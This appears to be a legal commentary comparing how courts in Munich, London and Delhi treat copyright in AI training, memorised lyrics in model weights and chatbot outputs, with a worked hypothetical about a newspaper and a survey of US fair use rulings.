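OpenAI said that GEMA had provoked ChatGPT's answers. To show how easily a user can do that, it gave ChatGPT a puzzle with 13 questions and told it to join the solutions into a sentence. One solution was six times six, and another was the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup win. The surname, Neuer, is also a form of the German word for "new". The result was a string of words from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad".

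The example helped GEMA more than OpenAI. The puzzle's writer had to know the lyrics already and put each word into a question. But GEMA's prompts contained little more than a title, so with web search off, the model was the only plausible source of the rest of the text.

OpenAI had a better point about the custom versions of ChatGPT, which GEMA's lawyers had instructed to act as an expert who knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. The court did not discuss this instruction in its reasons. It probably makes little difference, because telling a model that it knows a song does not give it the lyrics, and the tests with GPT-4 used the ordinary chatbot.

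The evidence does not fully support the court's conclusion that the models had taken over the lyrics completely. For five songs, the answers reproduced most of the text, but for the other four the court relied on shorter passages. ChatGPT gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" correctly and then made up the first verse. For "Männer", only 15 words matched exactly. GEMA argued that the models contained the full texts and that random choices in producing the answers had introduced the errors. That may be right, but the answers alone prove only that the models contained parts of these four songs. This was enough under German law because the court found each passage original enough for copyright protection.

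### Why text in the weights is a copy

Section 16 of the German Copyright Act gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. It implements Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive, which covers temporary and permanent copies made "in any manner or form". Germany's Federal Court of Justice defines a reproduction as a physical fixation that can make a work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. An MP3 file qualifies even though people need a player to hear it.

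The Munich judges applied both parts of this definition to the models' weights. They found that the lyrics were physically fixed because the weights contained them in a form that ChatGPT could reproduce. They also found that the lyrics were indirectly perceptible because anyone could display them on a screen with a simple prompt.

OpenAI objected that nobody could point to the parameters that held a given song. With every earlier technology, it said, some identifiable set of data represented the work, even if in fragments. The court replied that the law does not require the copy to have clear boundaries. It compared the weights to a type of JPEG file that scatters the information about a picture throughout the file, and to MP3 compression, which discards part of the original sound. The court saw no need to establish exactly how memorisation works, or whether to call it storage or learning.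 It found it sufficient that the model could generate probable sequences of words that recognisably reproduced the lyrics.

The comparison with MP3 is imperfect. An MP3 file exists to play one recording, while a language model's parameters serve many purposes, and a model that has memorised a song may still reproduce it with errors. But accepting OpenAI's objection would lead to an odd result. A company could spread a protected text through a file so large that nobody could find the parts, deliver the text on request, and still not be treated as having made a copy.

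Under the judges' definition, a physical fixation exists on every disk that holds the weights, wherever the training took place, though the judges did not spell out this implication.

### Why the text and data mining exception did not apply

Section 44b of the German Act, based on Article 4 of a 2019 EU directive, permits copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns and correlations. Owners can opt out by reserving their rights. The two sides disputed whether GEMA had done this effectively, but the court did not have to decide because it held that the exception did not cover memorised text.

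LG München I separated the assembly of a training dataset from the training itself. Converting works into a machine-readable format and saving them is preparation for analysis, and the data mining exception can cover it. The analysis does not infringe copyright if it extracts only information, such as grammar or common word combinations. Memorisation goes further because it leaves the work itself in the model, where it serves no further analysis. OpenAI's own evidence supported this reading, since it had described memorisation as a rare and unintended fault, and an accidental copy is hard to describe as one made for data mining.

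OpenAI argued that lawmakers meant the exception to promote AI, so it must cover every copy that training produces. The judges agreed that the exception applies to AI training in general. They refused to extend it to memorised works because authors would receive nothing for a use that damages their market, and because the developer alone creates the risk of memorisation.

The judges then added that the exception does not cover training on protected works if developers cannot prevent memorisation with current technology. OpenAI had told the court that it could not completely rule out outputs that reproduce memorised text. Read strictly, the remark would remove much of the exception that the judges had just said applies to AI training, so it could affect far more than the nine songs. It was not necessary to the decision, because the case did not cover copies made to build the training dataset.

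The court also rejected OpenAI's research defence, although a similar one succeeded provisionally under India's fair dealing exception. OpenAI relied on Germany's section 60d, which protects research organisations, and said its parent was a non-profit. But a body with commercial aims qualifies only if it puts all its profits back into research or has a state-recognised public interest mandate, and OpenAI had not said it met either condition. Unlike the Indian exception, the German one depends on the kind of organisation as well as the purpose of the use.

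### Who was responsible for the answers

OpenAI said that if an answer copied a song, the user had made the copy by typing the prompt. German courts treat whoever technically brings about a copy as its maker. For online radio recorders, that is the user, who picks a song and has the service record it.

The judges thought ChatGPT was different because OpenAI had determined what the model could reproduce. OpenAI had chosen the training data, designed the model and trained it. A question as open as "what is the text of this song?" did not dictate the words of the answer. The judges therefore held that OpenAI controlled the copying. They left open the possibility of a different result where a user provokes an output, as OpenAI had done with its puzzle.

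The court found a second infringement in ChatGPT's answers. Under section 19a, making a work available to the public means giving people access to it at a time and place of their choosing, whether or not anyone uses that access. Anyone with an internet connection could get the lyrics through ChatGPT, so OpenAI was making them available directly rather than merely acting as an intermediary like the operator of a hosting platform.

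The court also found that OpenAI had been at least negligent. It cited a 2021 study by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who had extracted more than 600 verbatim passages of training data from GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI knew about the results, since it had confirmed the matches and one of the study's authors worked there at the time. The judges refused OpenAI a six-month period to adapt, noting that more than a year had passed since GEMA's warning letter and that OpenAI itself had said training a new model takes six months.

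### Jurisdiction and German law

The judges dealt with jurisdiction in two sentences. For the Irish company, they cited Article 7(2) of the EU's Brussels I Regulation, which lets a claimant sue where the harmful event occurred or may occur. For the American company, they cited section 32 of the German Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a court hear claims about wrongful acts committed in its district. They did not say which event in Munich gave them jurisdiction.

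The Munich court's jurisdiction most likely rested on ChatGPT's availability in Munich. In *Pinckney*, a 2013 case about CDs sold online, the EU Court of Justice held that a website's accessibility in a country can be enough for jurisdiction over copyright infringement, though only for the damage in that country. Neither provision the Munich judges cited depends on the claimant's address, which was enough for jurisdiction in ANI's case in Delhi. OpenAI's recorded objections to admissibility concerned the wording of GEMA's claims and GEMA's right to bring them, not the location of any server.

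The court applied Article 8(1) of the EU's Rome II Regulation, under which the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection governs an infringement of intellectual property. GEMA sought protection for Germany, so German law determined whether the rights existed, who held them, how far they extended and what infringed them.

This rule determines which statute applies, not whether anyone did something in Germany that the statute prohibits. The judgment has no separate passage on that second point. OpenAI and ANI disagree on the same question about India in the Delhi case.

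### The server in Germany

Neither side disputed the most important fact about place, which is that OpenAI provides the chatbot and its underlying models on servers at several sites in the European Economic Area, one of them in Germany (paragraph 4). Since the court also found that the models contain the lyrics, there is a copy in Germany. This is true even if OpenAI trained the models in the United States or elsewhere, because loading a file with protected text onto a German server is itself an act of reproduction there.

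The judges never set out this reasoning. They explained why memorised text is a copy without referring back to the German server or saying where the weights were. They also did not record which of the two models had been on that server, or when.

In some passages, the judges wrote that training was the relevant stage for the claim about the models, and that the copies in the weights arose during OpenAI's training. If training was the only act of copying and it took place outside Germany, German copyright law would not cover it. On this reading, the court would have applied the German statute to an act abroad without explaining why.

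Other parts of the judgment fit better with copying on the server. In paragraph 220, the court explained that OpenAI was liable for the copies in the models because the companies provide them. It ordered each company to disclose its infringements from the date that company began offering the chatbot, rather than from the start of any training. GEMA had asked for those dates, so they are only modest evidence, but they are hard to explain if the court meant to penalize a training run that was already over. The inclusion of the Irish company also makes more sense this way, because it took over ChatGPT in Europe nine months after the release of GPT-4, long after the training that produced the original model had finished.

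OpenAI seems to have understood the claim in much the same way. When it asked for a large security payment, it said that a ban on copies in the models would force it to stop operating in Germany. A ban that covered only training abroad would not have had that effect.

The court therefore did not decide where the training took place or say that it was assuming a location, and its result does not depend on one. The judgment does not place the training in Germany. According to the court's summary of OpenAI's arguments, the company did not object that the training happened elsewhere. It may have seen little to gain from that objection, given its server in Germany.

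The court's order prohibits the two companies from reproducing the lyrics in language models, "as happened" in GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It doesn't mention servers or a country. *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, an entry in an online case tracker, says the court ordered OpenAI not to store the songs on infrastructure in Germany. That isn't the order's wording, but it is a sensible account of how far the order can reach, since GEMA sought protection only for Germany.

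The copies in the answers are easier to locate. The court found one in the working memory of the user's device and another on the cloud servers that keep the chat history. It did not say where those servers were, but when someone reads the lyrics on a phone in Germany, the copy in the phone's memory is in Germany. This part of the ruling would stand even if OpenAI had kept every model outside Germany.

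### How far the court disagreed with the London judgment

The Munich and London results on model weights look opposed, but most of the difference comes from what the claimants alleged and could prove.

Getty would probably have lost in Munich too if it had brought a claim about the weights on the same evidence. It had conceded that Stable Diffusion's weights did not store its pictures, and the judges would have had no output to compare with a photograph. GEMA argued that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics and used the models' answers as evidence. The Munich judges also accepted that a model can absorb information about works without copying them, which is close to Justice Smith's description of weights as the product of patterns and features.

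It is harder to say how GEMA would have fared in London. Justice Smith required an infringing copy to have contained a copy of the work at some point, and she could have found that a model contains a chorus if it can reproduce it when given the song's title. But she did not have to decide what it means for a neural network to contain a work, and an English judge might accept the objection that the Munich court rejected, that being able to generate a text is different from storing a copy of it.

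German and English law may therefore differ on how definite a copy in the weights has to be, but the London court has not yet decided the point. The claims also concerned different acts. Getty alleged secondary infringement through importing and distributing an article, while GEMA alleged that OpenAI had itself made copies. A claimant with GEMA's evidence and proof of copying on a British server could sue for primary infringement in London without relying on the rules on imports.

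### The Delhi court's reading of the Munich ruling

Justice Bansal distinguished the Munich ruling in paragraphs 117 to 119 of the Delhi High Court's judgment, on grounds of memorisation and prompting, not location. He did not treat it as support for applying domestic law to training abroad. It would have been weak support, because GEMA could rely on a server in Germany, while ANI had no such server in India.

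The distinction based on memorisation is sound because GEMA's lawyers had ruled out web search, while ANI's examples were newer than the models' training data and so could not show memorisation.

The distinction based on prompting is less convincing. ANI asked for the words "exactly" and GEMA's lawyers did not, but a person who asks for the text of a song also wants the exact words. The Munich court based its reasoning on the fact that the prompt did not contain the text, and ANI's request was not very different in that respect.

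The issues that the Delhi court framed in 2024 also did not include a claim like GEMA's, that the finished model is itself a copy. They covered the storage of ANI's works for training and their use in answers. Justice Bansal considered memorisation only as a possible explanation for ChatGPT's answers, and he wrote that his judgment uses "LLM" (large language model) and "ChatGPT" interchangeably. The Munich judges found separate infringements in the model and in the chatbot's answers. If an Indian claimant could prove memorisation and show that OpenAI kept the weights on a server in India, it could use the Munich reasoning without arguing about where the training began.

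### OpenAI's appeal

OpenAI's appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court (case 6 U 3662/25 e). No decision had appeared by 5 December 2026. At first instance, OpenAI estimated that an appeal hearing would take about 18 months to reach, which would mean spring 2027. In the meantime, GEMA can enforce each of the two prohibitions if it provides security of €200,000 to protect OpenAI if the appeal succeeds.

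The Munich Regional Court's ruling against Suno, the music generator, may reach the appeal judges soon afterwards. It concerned six songs, including "Atemlos" again and Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool". Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema* that Suno would have to pay damages, though the amount is still open. According to *KI-Urteil*, the court prohibited Suno from training its model on certain works without permission and from reproducing them. The OpenAI order contains no separate ban on training. If Suno trains its model outside Germany, such a ban requires an explanation of how German law covers that training, and the OpenAI ruling does not contain one.

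### Like Company v Google

GEMA had asked the Munich judges to pause the case and refer questions to the EU Court of Justice, whose interpretation of the copyright directives binds German courts. The judges declined, saying they had no doubts about the law. They also knew that a Hungarian court had already referred a similar case, *Like Company v Google Ireland*. GEMA warned that the Hungarian questions described the technology imprecisely, but the judges were convinced that the EU Court would understand the central issue, the training of a model on protected material, and give a well-founded decision.

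That confidence may have been misplaced. Like Company, a Hungarian news publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. Google's lawyers, Hengeler Mueller, describe it as the first case in which the EU Court will assess generative AI under copyright law. The Court's Grand Chamber, a panel of 15 judges for important cases, heard it on 10 March 2026. An Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, gave his opinion, Szpunar (2026), *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, on 3 November. He considers the two questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles.

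His opinion does discuss whether EU copyright law can protect works against training outside the Union, as well as the trained model itself, but only after he concludes that the training questions are inadmissible. If the Court agrees that they are, it need not address either subject, and his discussion of them will have only persuasive value.

The questions Szpunar considers admissible are about Gemini's answers. The publisher, Like Company, relies on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications. Szpunar presumes that Gemini retrieved Like Company's articles when users asked about them. He regards this retrieval as an online use, and he thinks EU law can regulate it consistently with the principle of territoriality. Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may* (2026) reported his view that Gemini's use of publishers'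 articles to answer queries may breach copyright rules. On his approach, EU law can cover the use of an article to answer someone in Hungary even if it does not cover the model's training.

The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not given judgment by 5 December 2026, so *Like Company* has not yet settled anything about place. If the Court declines to answer the training questions, the Munich Higher Regional Court could refer its own. Its case has the advantage that OpenAI admits the works were in the training data. If OpenAI's case went on to the Federal Court of Justice, that court would have to refer any question of EU law that was still unclear and necessary to its decision. The place of training would be such a question only if the German courts treated the training itself as the infringement, rather than the presence of the lyrics on a server in Germany.

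## The same facts under each court's approach

An invented case makes the Delhi, London and Munich approaches easier to compare, because it holds the facts constant.

The Courier is a newspaper with a free website, hosted on a server in its home country. An American developer runs a crawler in the United States that collects 10,000 Courier articles. The developer stores the articles, trains a model on them and keeps the model's weights, all in the United States. It then offers a chatbot that uses the model to people in the Courier's country over the internet. The chatbot's answers do not repeat the Courier's wording. The developer has no licence, and it admits that it stored the articles.

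The home country is India under the Delhi court's approach and OpenAI's, the UK under the London court's, and Germany under the Munich court's. No court has decided this exact case, so all the results are inferences, some more certain than others.

| Approach | Act that counts | Where it happens | What the Courier must prove | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi chain-of-events reasoning | Storing the articles, judged together with access and transmission | In a chain that starts in India and ends in the US | That the developer accessed the articles from India and stored them | Indian law can apply, but fair dealing protects the developer |
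| OpenAI's position | Storing the articles | In the US | That the developer made a lasting copy in India | The training claim fails |
| UK, primary infringement | Copying the articles | In the US | That the developer copied them onto a computer in the UK | The claim fails |
| UK, secondary infringement | Importing or dealing in an infringing copy | In the UK, once the copy arrives | That the weights came to the UK and are an infringing copy, and that the developer knew or had reason to believe this | The claim fails because the weights stayed abroad |
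| Munich | Keeping recognisable text in the weights, or showing it in answers | Where the weights are stored, and where users read the answers | That the model can reproduce recognisable text | The claim fails |

The location of the weights in the Munich row is the least certain entry. The Munich judges never said where the copy in OpenAI's models was, but OpenAI had a server in Germany, while the Courier's developer has none there.

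The Courier loses under every approach, but in Delhi it loses because of an exception, and ANI is challenging that part of the July ruling. According to Business Standard, ANI argues that Indian law provides for "fair dealing", not "fair use", the broader American exception. If ANI wins on that point and OpenAI loses its argument about territory, the Courier could win its training claim in India, though it would still lose in London and Munich.

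### The website is hosted abroad

If the Courier rents its web server in the United States, only the Delhi result is in doubt, because the articles' place of origin matters only under the chain-of-events reasoning.

The Courier could argue that "access from India" covers Indian works wherever their owner hosts them. The Copyright Act, in the text published by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, defines published literature as an "Indian work" if its author is an Indian citizen or it was first published in India. But sections 14 and 51, which list the owner's rights and define infringement, do not use the term. A court that took the judge's words literally would probably find that this chain does not begin in India. The Courier would then have to rely on the judge's other reason, the link between the training and the answers users see in India.

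### A third party collected the articles

Now suppose a non-profit archive collected the articles and the developer downloaded them from it. If the archive's computers are in the United States, the results stay the same under OpenAI's position and in London and Munich. In Delhi, the Courier would have to link the developer to the archive's access to the website. Section 14 covers authorising a restricted act as well as doing it, so a developer that commissioned a crawl in India might be liable for the copies, but one that only found the archive online probably would not be.

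If the archive saved the articles on a computer in the Courier's country, the Courier could sue over that copy under any of the approaches, but it could normally sue only the archive. In Germany, the data mining exception might protect the archive.

In India, the archive would have a weaker defence than the developer. The Delhi High Court discussed an earlier case against Jiwan Publishing House, which had printed past papers from a national school examination board. Jiwan could not rely on its customers' research as a defence, because the exception protects the person doing the research. Justice Bansal distinguished that case because OpenAI had not given ANI's articles to anyone else. An archive that supplies articles to developers looks more like Jiwan.

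The archive's infringement would not necessarily defeat the developer's own fair dealing defence. ANI argued that the defence covers electronic storage only if the stored copy is not itself infringing. Justice Bansal held that this condition applies only to computer programs. He added that ANI had not accused OpenAI of using unauthorised sources or bypassing a paywall. A developer that knowingly used a pirate collection might therefore find it harder to show that its use was fair.

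### Users download the weights

Suppose the developer publishes the weights and a company in the Courier's country downloads them. In the UK, this could be secondary infringement, because the London judgment recognised that an "article" can be intangible, so the download could count as an import (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*).

The Courier still loses if the weights have never contained its text, under the London ruling quoted in Engadget's *UK High Court sides with Stability AI over Getty in copyright case*. Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an infringing copy need not be an actual copy. If the Court of Appeal accepts that argument, the Courier could win without evidence of memorisation, provided it meets the other conditions in the table.

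Under the Munich approach, the download provides the missing link to Germany by putting a copy of the weights there. The Courier would still have to show that the weights contain recognisable parts of its articles. OpenAI's position probably leads to the same requirement in India, since storing a file there reproduces the Courier's work only if the file contains some of that work.

The download should make little difference to the chain-of-events reasoning or to fair dealing, since the stored articles stay private unless users can extract them from the weights.

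### The model repeats an article word for word

The weights are in the United States, as in the original facts. A user in the Courier's country turns off web search and asks for an article by its headline, and the chatbot repeats the whole article. The Courier now has an output claim, which does not depend on where the training took place, and it would probably win that claim in all three countries.

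In India, the Courier would have to show that someone who has read or seen both works would get an "unmistakable impression" that the later one is a copy. This is the Supreme Court's test in *R.G. Anand*, a 1978 case about a play and a film, and a complete article would easily meet it. Adarsh Ramanujan, one of the Delhi court's advisers, submitted that showing memorised text to the public would infringe even if the developer had not meant the model to memorise it. In Germany, the user's phone or computer holds a copy of the answer. The result in the UK is less certain because Getty dropped its output claim before the court ruled on it, but a full copy on a British user's device seems a clear case of reproduction.

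The courts might differ if the chatbot repeated only a sentence or two. Justice Bansal compared the works as a whole and said the threshold for similarity is higher for news than for song lyrics. The Munich judges accepted a match of 15 words from one song. An unusual opening phrase in a Courier article might therefore be protected in Munich but not in Delhi. A plain statement of fact would probably not be protected in either court, since the Munich judges also required the matching passage to be original.

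The model's repetition of the article also supports the Courier's training claim in India. It is strong evidence that the article was in the training data, which ANI could not show for any particular article. It also weakens the developer's fair dealing defence, because the text has reached the public through the model. But if OpenAI is right about territory, better evidence of training in America does not help that claim.

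In Munich and London, the answer would also be evidence that the weights contain the article. On the original facts, this probably adds nothing to the output claim, because the weights are in the United States. If people could also download the weights, the Munich court's reasoning would support a claim over the copy in Germany, and in the UK the weights could be an infringing copy even under the London judge's narrow interpretation. This result would require both memorisation and a download.

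### The chatbot retrieves the article when the user asks

Suppose the chatbot gives the same word-for-word answer, but only after fetching the article from the Courier's website. The output claim is just as strong because the user receives the same text, but the answer is no longer evidence of memorisation or training. It therefore supports no claim over the weights in Germany and does not strengthen the training claim in India.

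If retrieval leads only to a summary in different words, the result is less clear. ANI had not raised retrieval in its written claim, and Justice Bansal left open whether answers produced this way infringe. Ramanujan thought the issue should go to trial. An Indian publisher would do better to plead retrieval from the start and file examples of answers that closely match its articles. In *Advance Local Media v Cohere*, an American case that ANI cited, publishers gave 75 examples of copying and alleged that 50 were verbatim. The court refused to dismiss the challenged claims at an early stage.

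The chain-of-events reasoning may suit retrieval better than training. When a user in Delhi makes a request, the system fetches a page from a server in India and sends back an answer within seconds. The sequence begins and ends in India, whereas training begins there and ends in the United States. Justice Bansal did not apply his reasoning to retrieval, so this is an inference. OpenAI could still reply that fetching a page is only access, and that any copy made while the model prepares its answer is on a foreign server.

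In Germany, the Courier might also have a claim under the EU right of press publishers, if the EU Court of Justice follows its Advocate General's opinion in *Like Company v Google*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* describes the opinion as a signal that developers should prevent their systems from reproducing news articles. The right does not cover very short extracts, so a brief summary might fall outside it. The UK has not adopted this right, so a British publisher would have to show that the answer copied a substantial part of an article.

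### The developer does not offer the chatbot at home

If the developer blocks users in the Courier's country, any claim over answers there disappears, and so does any import of the weights. The training claim still fails in London and Munich and under OpenAI's position, because the developer makes no copy in the Courier's country.

In Delhi, by contrast, the Courier's training claim could survive the territorial objection. The Courier's office would still give the court jurisdiction under section 62(2). The training would no longer be connected to answers in India, but the chain of access, transmission and storage would be the same. Taken literally, the chain-of-events reasoning applies Indian copyright law to a developer with no users in India simply because it copied pages from an Indian server. Justice Bansal did not consider such a developer, and a later court might treat OpenAI's Indian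 business as essential to his conclusion.

Blocking Indian users could even weaken the developer's fair dealing defence. Justice Bansal found OpenAI's use fair partly because of the technology's public benefit, and Indians would gain less from a chatbot they could not use. But the chatbot would also be less likely to take readers from the Courier in India, which would help the developer on market harm.

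### An Indian claim over imported weights

India, like the UK, has a rule on imports. Section 51(b)(iv) of the Copyright Act makes it an infringement to import "infringing copies" of a work into India, except for one copy for the importer's private and domestic use.

The Indian rule is easier on claimants in one respect. Section 51(b) lacks the knowledge requirement that Hogan Lovells describes in UK law, although India's Parliament did include one in the nearby rule about people who let others use their premises for infringing performances. An Indian publisher would therefore not need internal messages like those Getty found at Stability AI to prove knowledge.

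The definition of an infringing copy is harder to satisfy. For a literary work, section 2(m) of India's Copyright Act defines it as a "reproduction" that is "made or imported in contravention of the provisions of this Act". UK law refers to an "article", so Getty could argue that the weights need not contain a copy of anything. That argument is hard to make in India because the definition requires a "reproduction". Even if Getty wins its appeal, an Indian publisher would probably still have to prove that the model memorised its work.

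A second difficulty is that section 2(m) has no hypothetical test like the UK's, so making or importing the copy must actually have broken the Indian Act. If the Act does not cover copying abroad, a copy made in the United States was not "made in contravention" of it. The publisher would then have to show that the import was the contravention. But section 51(b)(iv) prohibits importing a copy only if it is infringing, so the argument is circular. The Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, notes that section 14 does not solve this, since it gives the owner no right to control imports.

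The Delhi court's reasoning could resolve this circularity. If Indian law covers a chain of events that ends in storage abroad, a copy made at the end of that chain could be "made in contravention" of the Act. This would help only if the court extended the chain from the stored articles to the finished weights, which Justice Bansal did not do. OpenAI's challenge could also overturn the reasoning entirely.

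Indian law once had a test much like the UK's, which the Supreme Court of India considered in *Gramophone Company of India v Birendra Bahadur Pandey* (1984). A company in Kathmandu had ordered music cassettes from Singapore, and they were at the port of Calcutta, waiting to go on to Nepal. The Gramophone Company suspected piracy and asked the Registrar of Copyrights to act under section 53, which then let the Registrar bar copies made abroad "which if made in India would infringe copyright". The court held that goods passing through India to another country were still imports, because importing means bringing something into India from outside.

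This history gives only modest support to a publisher arguing that Parliament always meant foreign copies to face a hypothetical test. Parliament put the test in a provision about stopping goods at the border, rather than in the definition of an infringing copy. In 2012 it replaced that provision with a procedure for notifying customs, which does not contain the test.

Cases about parallel imports, which are genuine copies sold abroad and brought into India without the Indian rights holder's permission, offer more guidance. In a 2005 Bombay case published by LatestLaws, the claimant objected to imports of Tintin books that the American publisher was licensed to sell only in the United States. The article *Exhaustion* says that Indian courts have held such imports unlawful, and argues that those rulings were wrong. A proposed amendment would have exempted some copies published abroad with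 the author's permission. According to NCAER, the economic research council that the government asked to study the issue, Parliament left the amendment out of the 2012 Act at the urging of industry representatives.

If importing a lawfully printed book can make it an infringing copy, a claimant may not need to show that making it broke Indian law. By inference, the same could apply to weights that contain unlicensed text. But a court would first have to decide whether the weights are a reproduction, as a Tintin book plainly is. No known Indian decision applies section 51(b)(iv) to a model's weights.

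Even if the publisher proved memorisation, the import rule might add little to a case about downloads. Saving the weights on a computer in India would reproduce the memorised text there, so the publisher could rely on the ordinary right of reproduction. The import rule would be more useful against a company that brought in phones or laptops with the model already installed, because it might not have made any copies itself. The importer could still have a defence under section 52, because Justice Bansal wrote that a copy made in accordance with that section is not an infringing copy. The finding that training is private would be a weak basis for that defence if buyers could extract the Courier's articles from their phones.

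The July judgment records no import claim by ANI. Both claims it describes concern reproduction, and LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* places the training claim under section 14(a)(i). The parties argued about the phrase "infringing copy" only in connection with fair dealing.

ANI argued that training turns its articles into vectors (lists of numbers) that remain in the model, and that these infringe its copyright even if they are only an adaptation of its works. This could have been the start of an import claim, though section 2(m) refers to reproductions and might not cover adaptations. ANI would also have needed evidence that someone had brought the model into India, and the judgment records none.

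## Whether training abroad lets developers escape copyright law

Justice Bansal worried that a strict territorial rule would let developers avoid Indian copyright law by moving the last step abroad. According to a summary on Mondaq, he also held that copyright owners could not be left without a remedy. Whether these concerns are justified depends on why developers train where they do and what copyright owners can do in the country where the training took place.

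### Why developers train where they do

The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed a consultation with 11,520 responses, in which large AI companies indicated that they train their foundation models (general-purpose models that other products build on) outside the UK, usually in the United States. The government expects flexible copyright laws to attract training. It also lists computing resources, energy costs, support for small companies and other regulation as factors in where companies train, without ranking them.

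This evidence is thin. The UK government called its own evidence on how copyright affects AI development there "limited and uncertain". Many respondents also wanted a particular law, and a developer lobbying for a wider exception has a reason to say that strict laws drive training away.

Developers' choices are more informative. Singapore has an exception that covers commercial AI training, and it can protect a developer that unknowingly used infringing copies. In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which courts assess case by case, and copyright owners had reportedly started more than 70 cases there by March 2026. If copyright law decided where developers train, the largest ones would have good reason to train in Singapore. They mostly haven't moved, which suggests that chips, power and existing data centres matter more to them. This evidence isn't conclusive, because they may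 have thought fair use was safe enough when they began, and a data centre is hard to move when the law changes.

OpenAI is an American company that says it trains its models in America, so it is a poor example of a developer training abroad to avoid copyright law. Stability AI, an English company that rented American computers, is a better example, although it may have rented them simply because it needed processors.

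Justice Bansal's concern is more convincing for storage and small models than for the largest training runs. A developer in Bengaluru could rent computers in Singapore, collect Indian articles there, train a small model and download the weights to India. If OpenAI is right about territory, Indian copyright law would not cover the training. But the UK government thinks small companies are less able than large ones to manage the cost and legal risk of training overseas. It also expects that UK companies that fine-tune models (train existing models further on specialist data) will find it harder to do that work abroad.

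The Bengaluru developer also has little reason to leave now, since Justice Bansal provisionally found this kind of training lawful in India. The developer would have more reason to leave if ANI got his fair dealing finding overturned, or if India began charging developers for training.

### Suing in the United States

Some lawyers in the UK think training abroad is an effective way to escape copyright law. The University of London commentary concluded from the Getty case that UK copyright law does not reach companies that train outside the UK. The law firm Sidley's *UK First Copyright vs AI Decision* (2025) similarly described the legal threat to such companies as small. Both discussed UK law, but a developer can still face a claim in the country where it made the copies.

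Under the Berne Convention, Indian and British works have copyright in the United States. An owner who sued there would benefit from OpenAI's position in Delhi, which is that it stored and processed its training data on American servers. That position would make it hard for the company to argue in a California court that the copying happened elsewhere.

Foreign news agencies have used American courts before. In *Itar-Tass v Russian Kurier* (1998), a Russian-language newspaper in New York copied hundreds of articles from the Russian press. The federal appeals court in New York applied Russian law to decide who owned the articles and American law to decide whether the newspaper had infringed copyright. Itar-Tass, a news agency, could sue over its own reports because Russian law treated it as their owner. ANI would similarly rely on Indian law to prove that it owns its reports.

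Registration with the US Copyright Office has more effect on how much money a foreign owner can claim than on whether it can sue. Section 411(a) of the US Copyright Act normally requires the owner of a "United States work" to register it before suing, but not the owner of a foreign work. The distinction is less clear for web pages. A work published in the US and abroad at the same time can count as a United States work, and American judges have disagreed about whether posting something online publishes it everywhere at once, so a careful Indian publisher would register before suing.

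Section 412 also applies to foreign works. An owner who registers after the infringement began cannot claim statutory damages or legal fees, unless it registered within three months of publication. Statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of loss, normally range from $750 to $30,000 for each work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In 2009 a New York judge ruled under section 412 that English football's Premier League, which was suing YouTube, could not claim statutory damages for unregistered footage, apart from certain live broadcasts.

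The difference can be very large. If the Courier, the invented newspaper with 10,000 copied articles, had registered them all in time, and the court counted each as a separate work, its statutory damages would normally start at $7.5 million. Without timely registration, it would have to prove its own losses or show how much of the developer's profit came from the infringement. A court can measure the loss by a reasonable licence fee. ANI could use the licence it offered OpenAI as evidence, but an asking price doesn't prove what a buyer would have paid.

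In 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, in a settlement with authors over pirated books. The settlement covered only books that their owners had registered with the US Copyright Office within set time limits, so a British novelist whose publisher had never registered the book there received nothing.

News publishers can now register their articles more cheaply. Since 2024, the US Copyright Office has accepted a single $95 application for a month's updates to a news website. This helps with future articles, but it cannot restore statutory damages for articles that a developer copied years ago.

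Even without registration, the owner of a foreign work can ask an American court for an injunction or the destruction of infringing copies. The court could order OpenAI to delete files in America, whereas the same order from a Delhi court would have to take effect abroad.

American courts have also let copyright owners claim some profits made abroad. In a dispute over news footage of the 1992 Los Angeles riots, the federal appeals court in California held that the owner could claim profits Reuters had made overseas, because the unlawful copying had begun in New York. This resembles the Delhi court's chain-of-events reasoning, but the American chain starts with an act that infringes American copyright, whereas access in India does not infringe Indian copyright.

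An American claim would have practical drawbacks for ANI, which would need American lawyers and has only three years to sue. Many American courts count that period from when the owner discovered the infringement, or should have. ANI sued OpenAI in Delhi in November 2024, so in those courts its time to sue over the same copying would run out by November 2027.

Getty Images has sued Stability AI in both Britain and America. Tobitt (2025), in *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*, reported that the American case was continuing after the London judgment. According to the law firm Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*, Getty said it would use the London court's findings of fact in the American case, including those about the use of its works in training. Evidence that did not show copying in Britain may therefore help Getty in America, although the American court will make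 its own findings.

### Fair use after the 2025 and 2026 rulings

A right to sue in America does little for copyright owners if American law permits the training. US judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair: its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work was used and the effect on the work's market. They have not agreed on whether AI training is fair.

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled within days of each other. One held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The other ruled for Meta, the owner of Facebook, because the authors suing it had produced too little evidence of market harm. Managing IP's *ANI v OpenAI* notes that the Meta ruling covered only the 13 authors in the case and did not declare Meta's training lawful.

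Copyright owners won a more important ruling in September 2026. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court had upheld a decision against Ross Intelligence, which had copied Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal rulings to train a competing legal research tool. ANI could rely on this ruling, and OpenAI would have to distinguish its case from Ross's. OpenAI does not run a news agency, and Justice Bansal found, under Indian law, that ChatGPT was no substitute for ANI. The US ruling does not bind the federal courts in New York or California.

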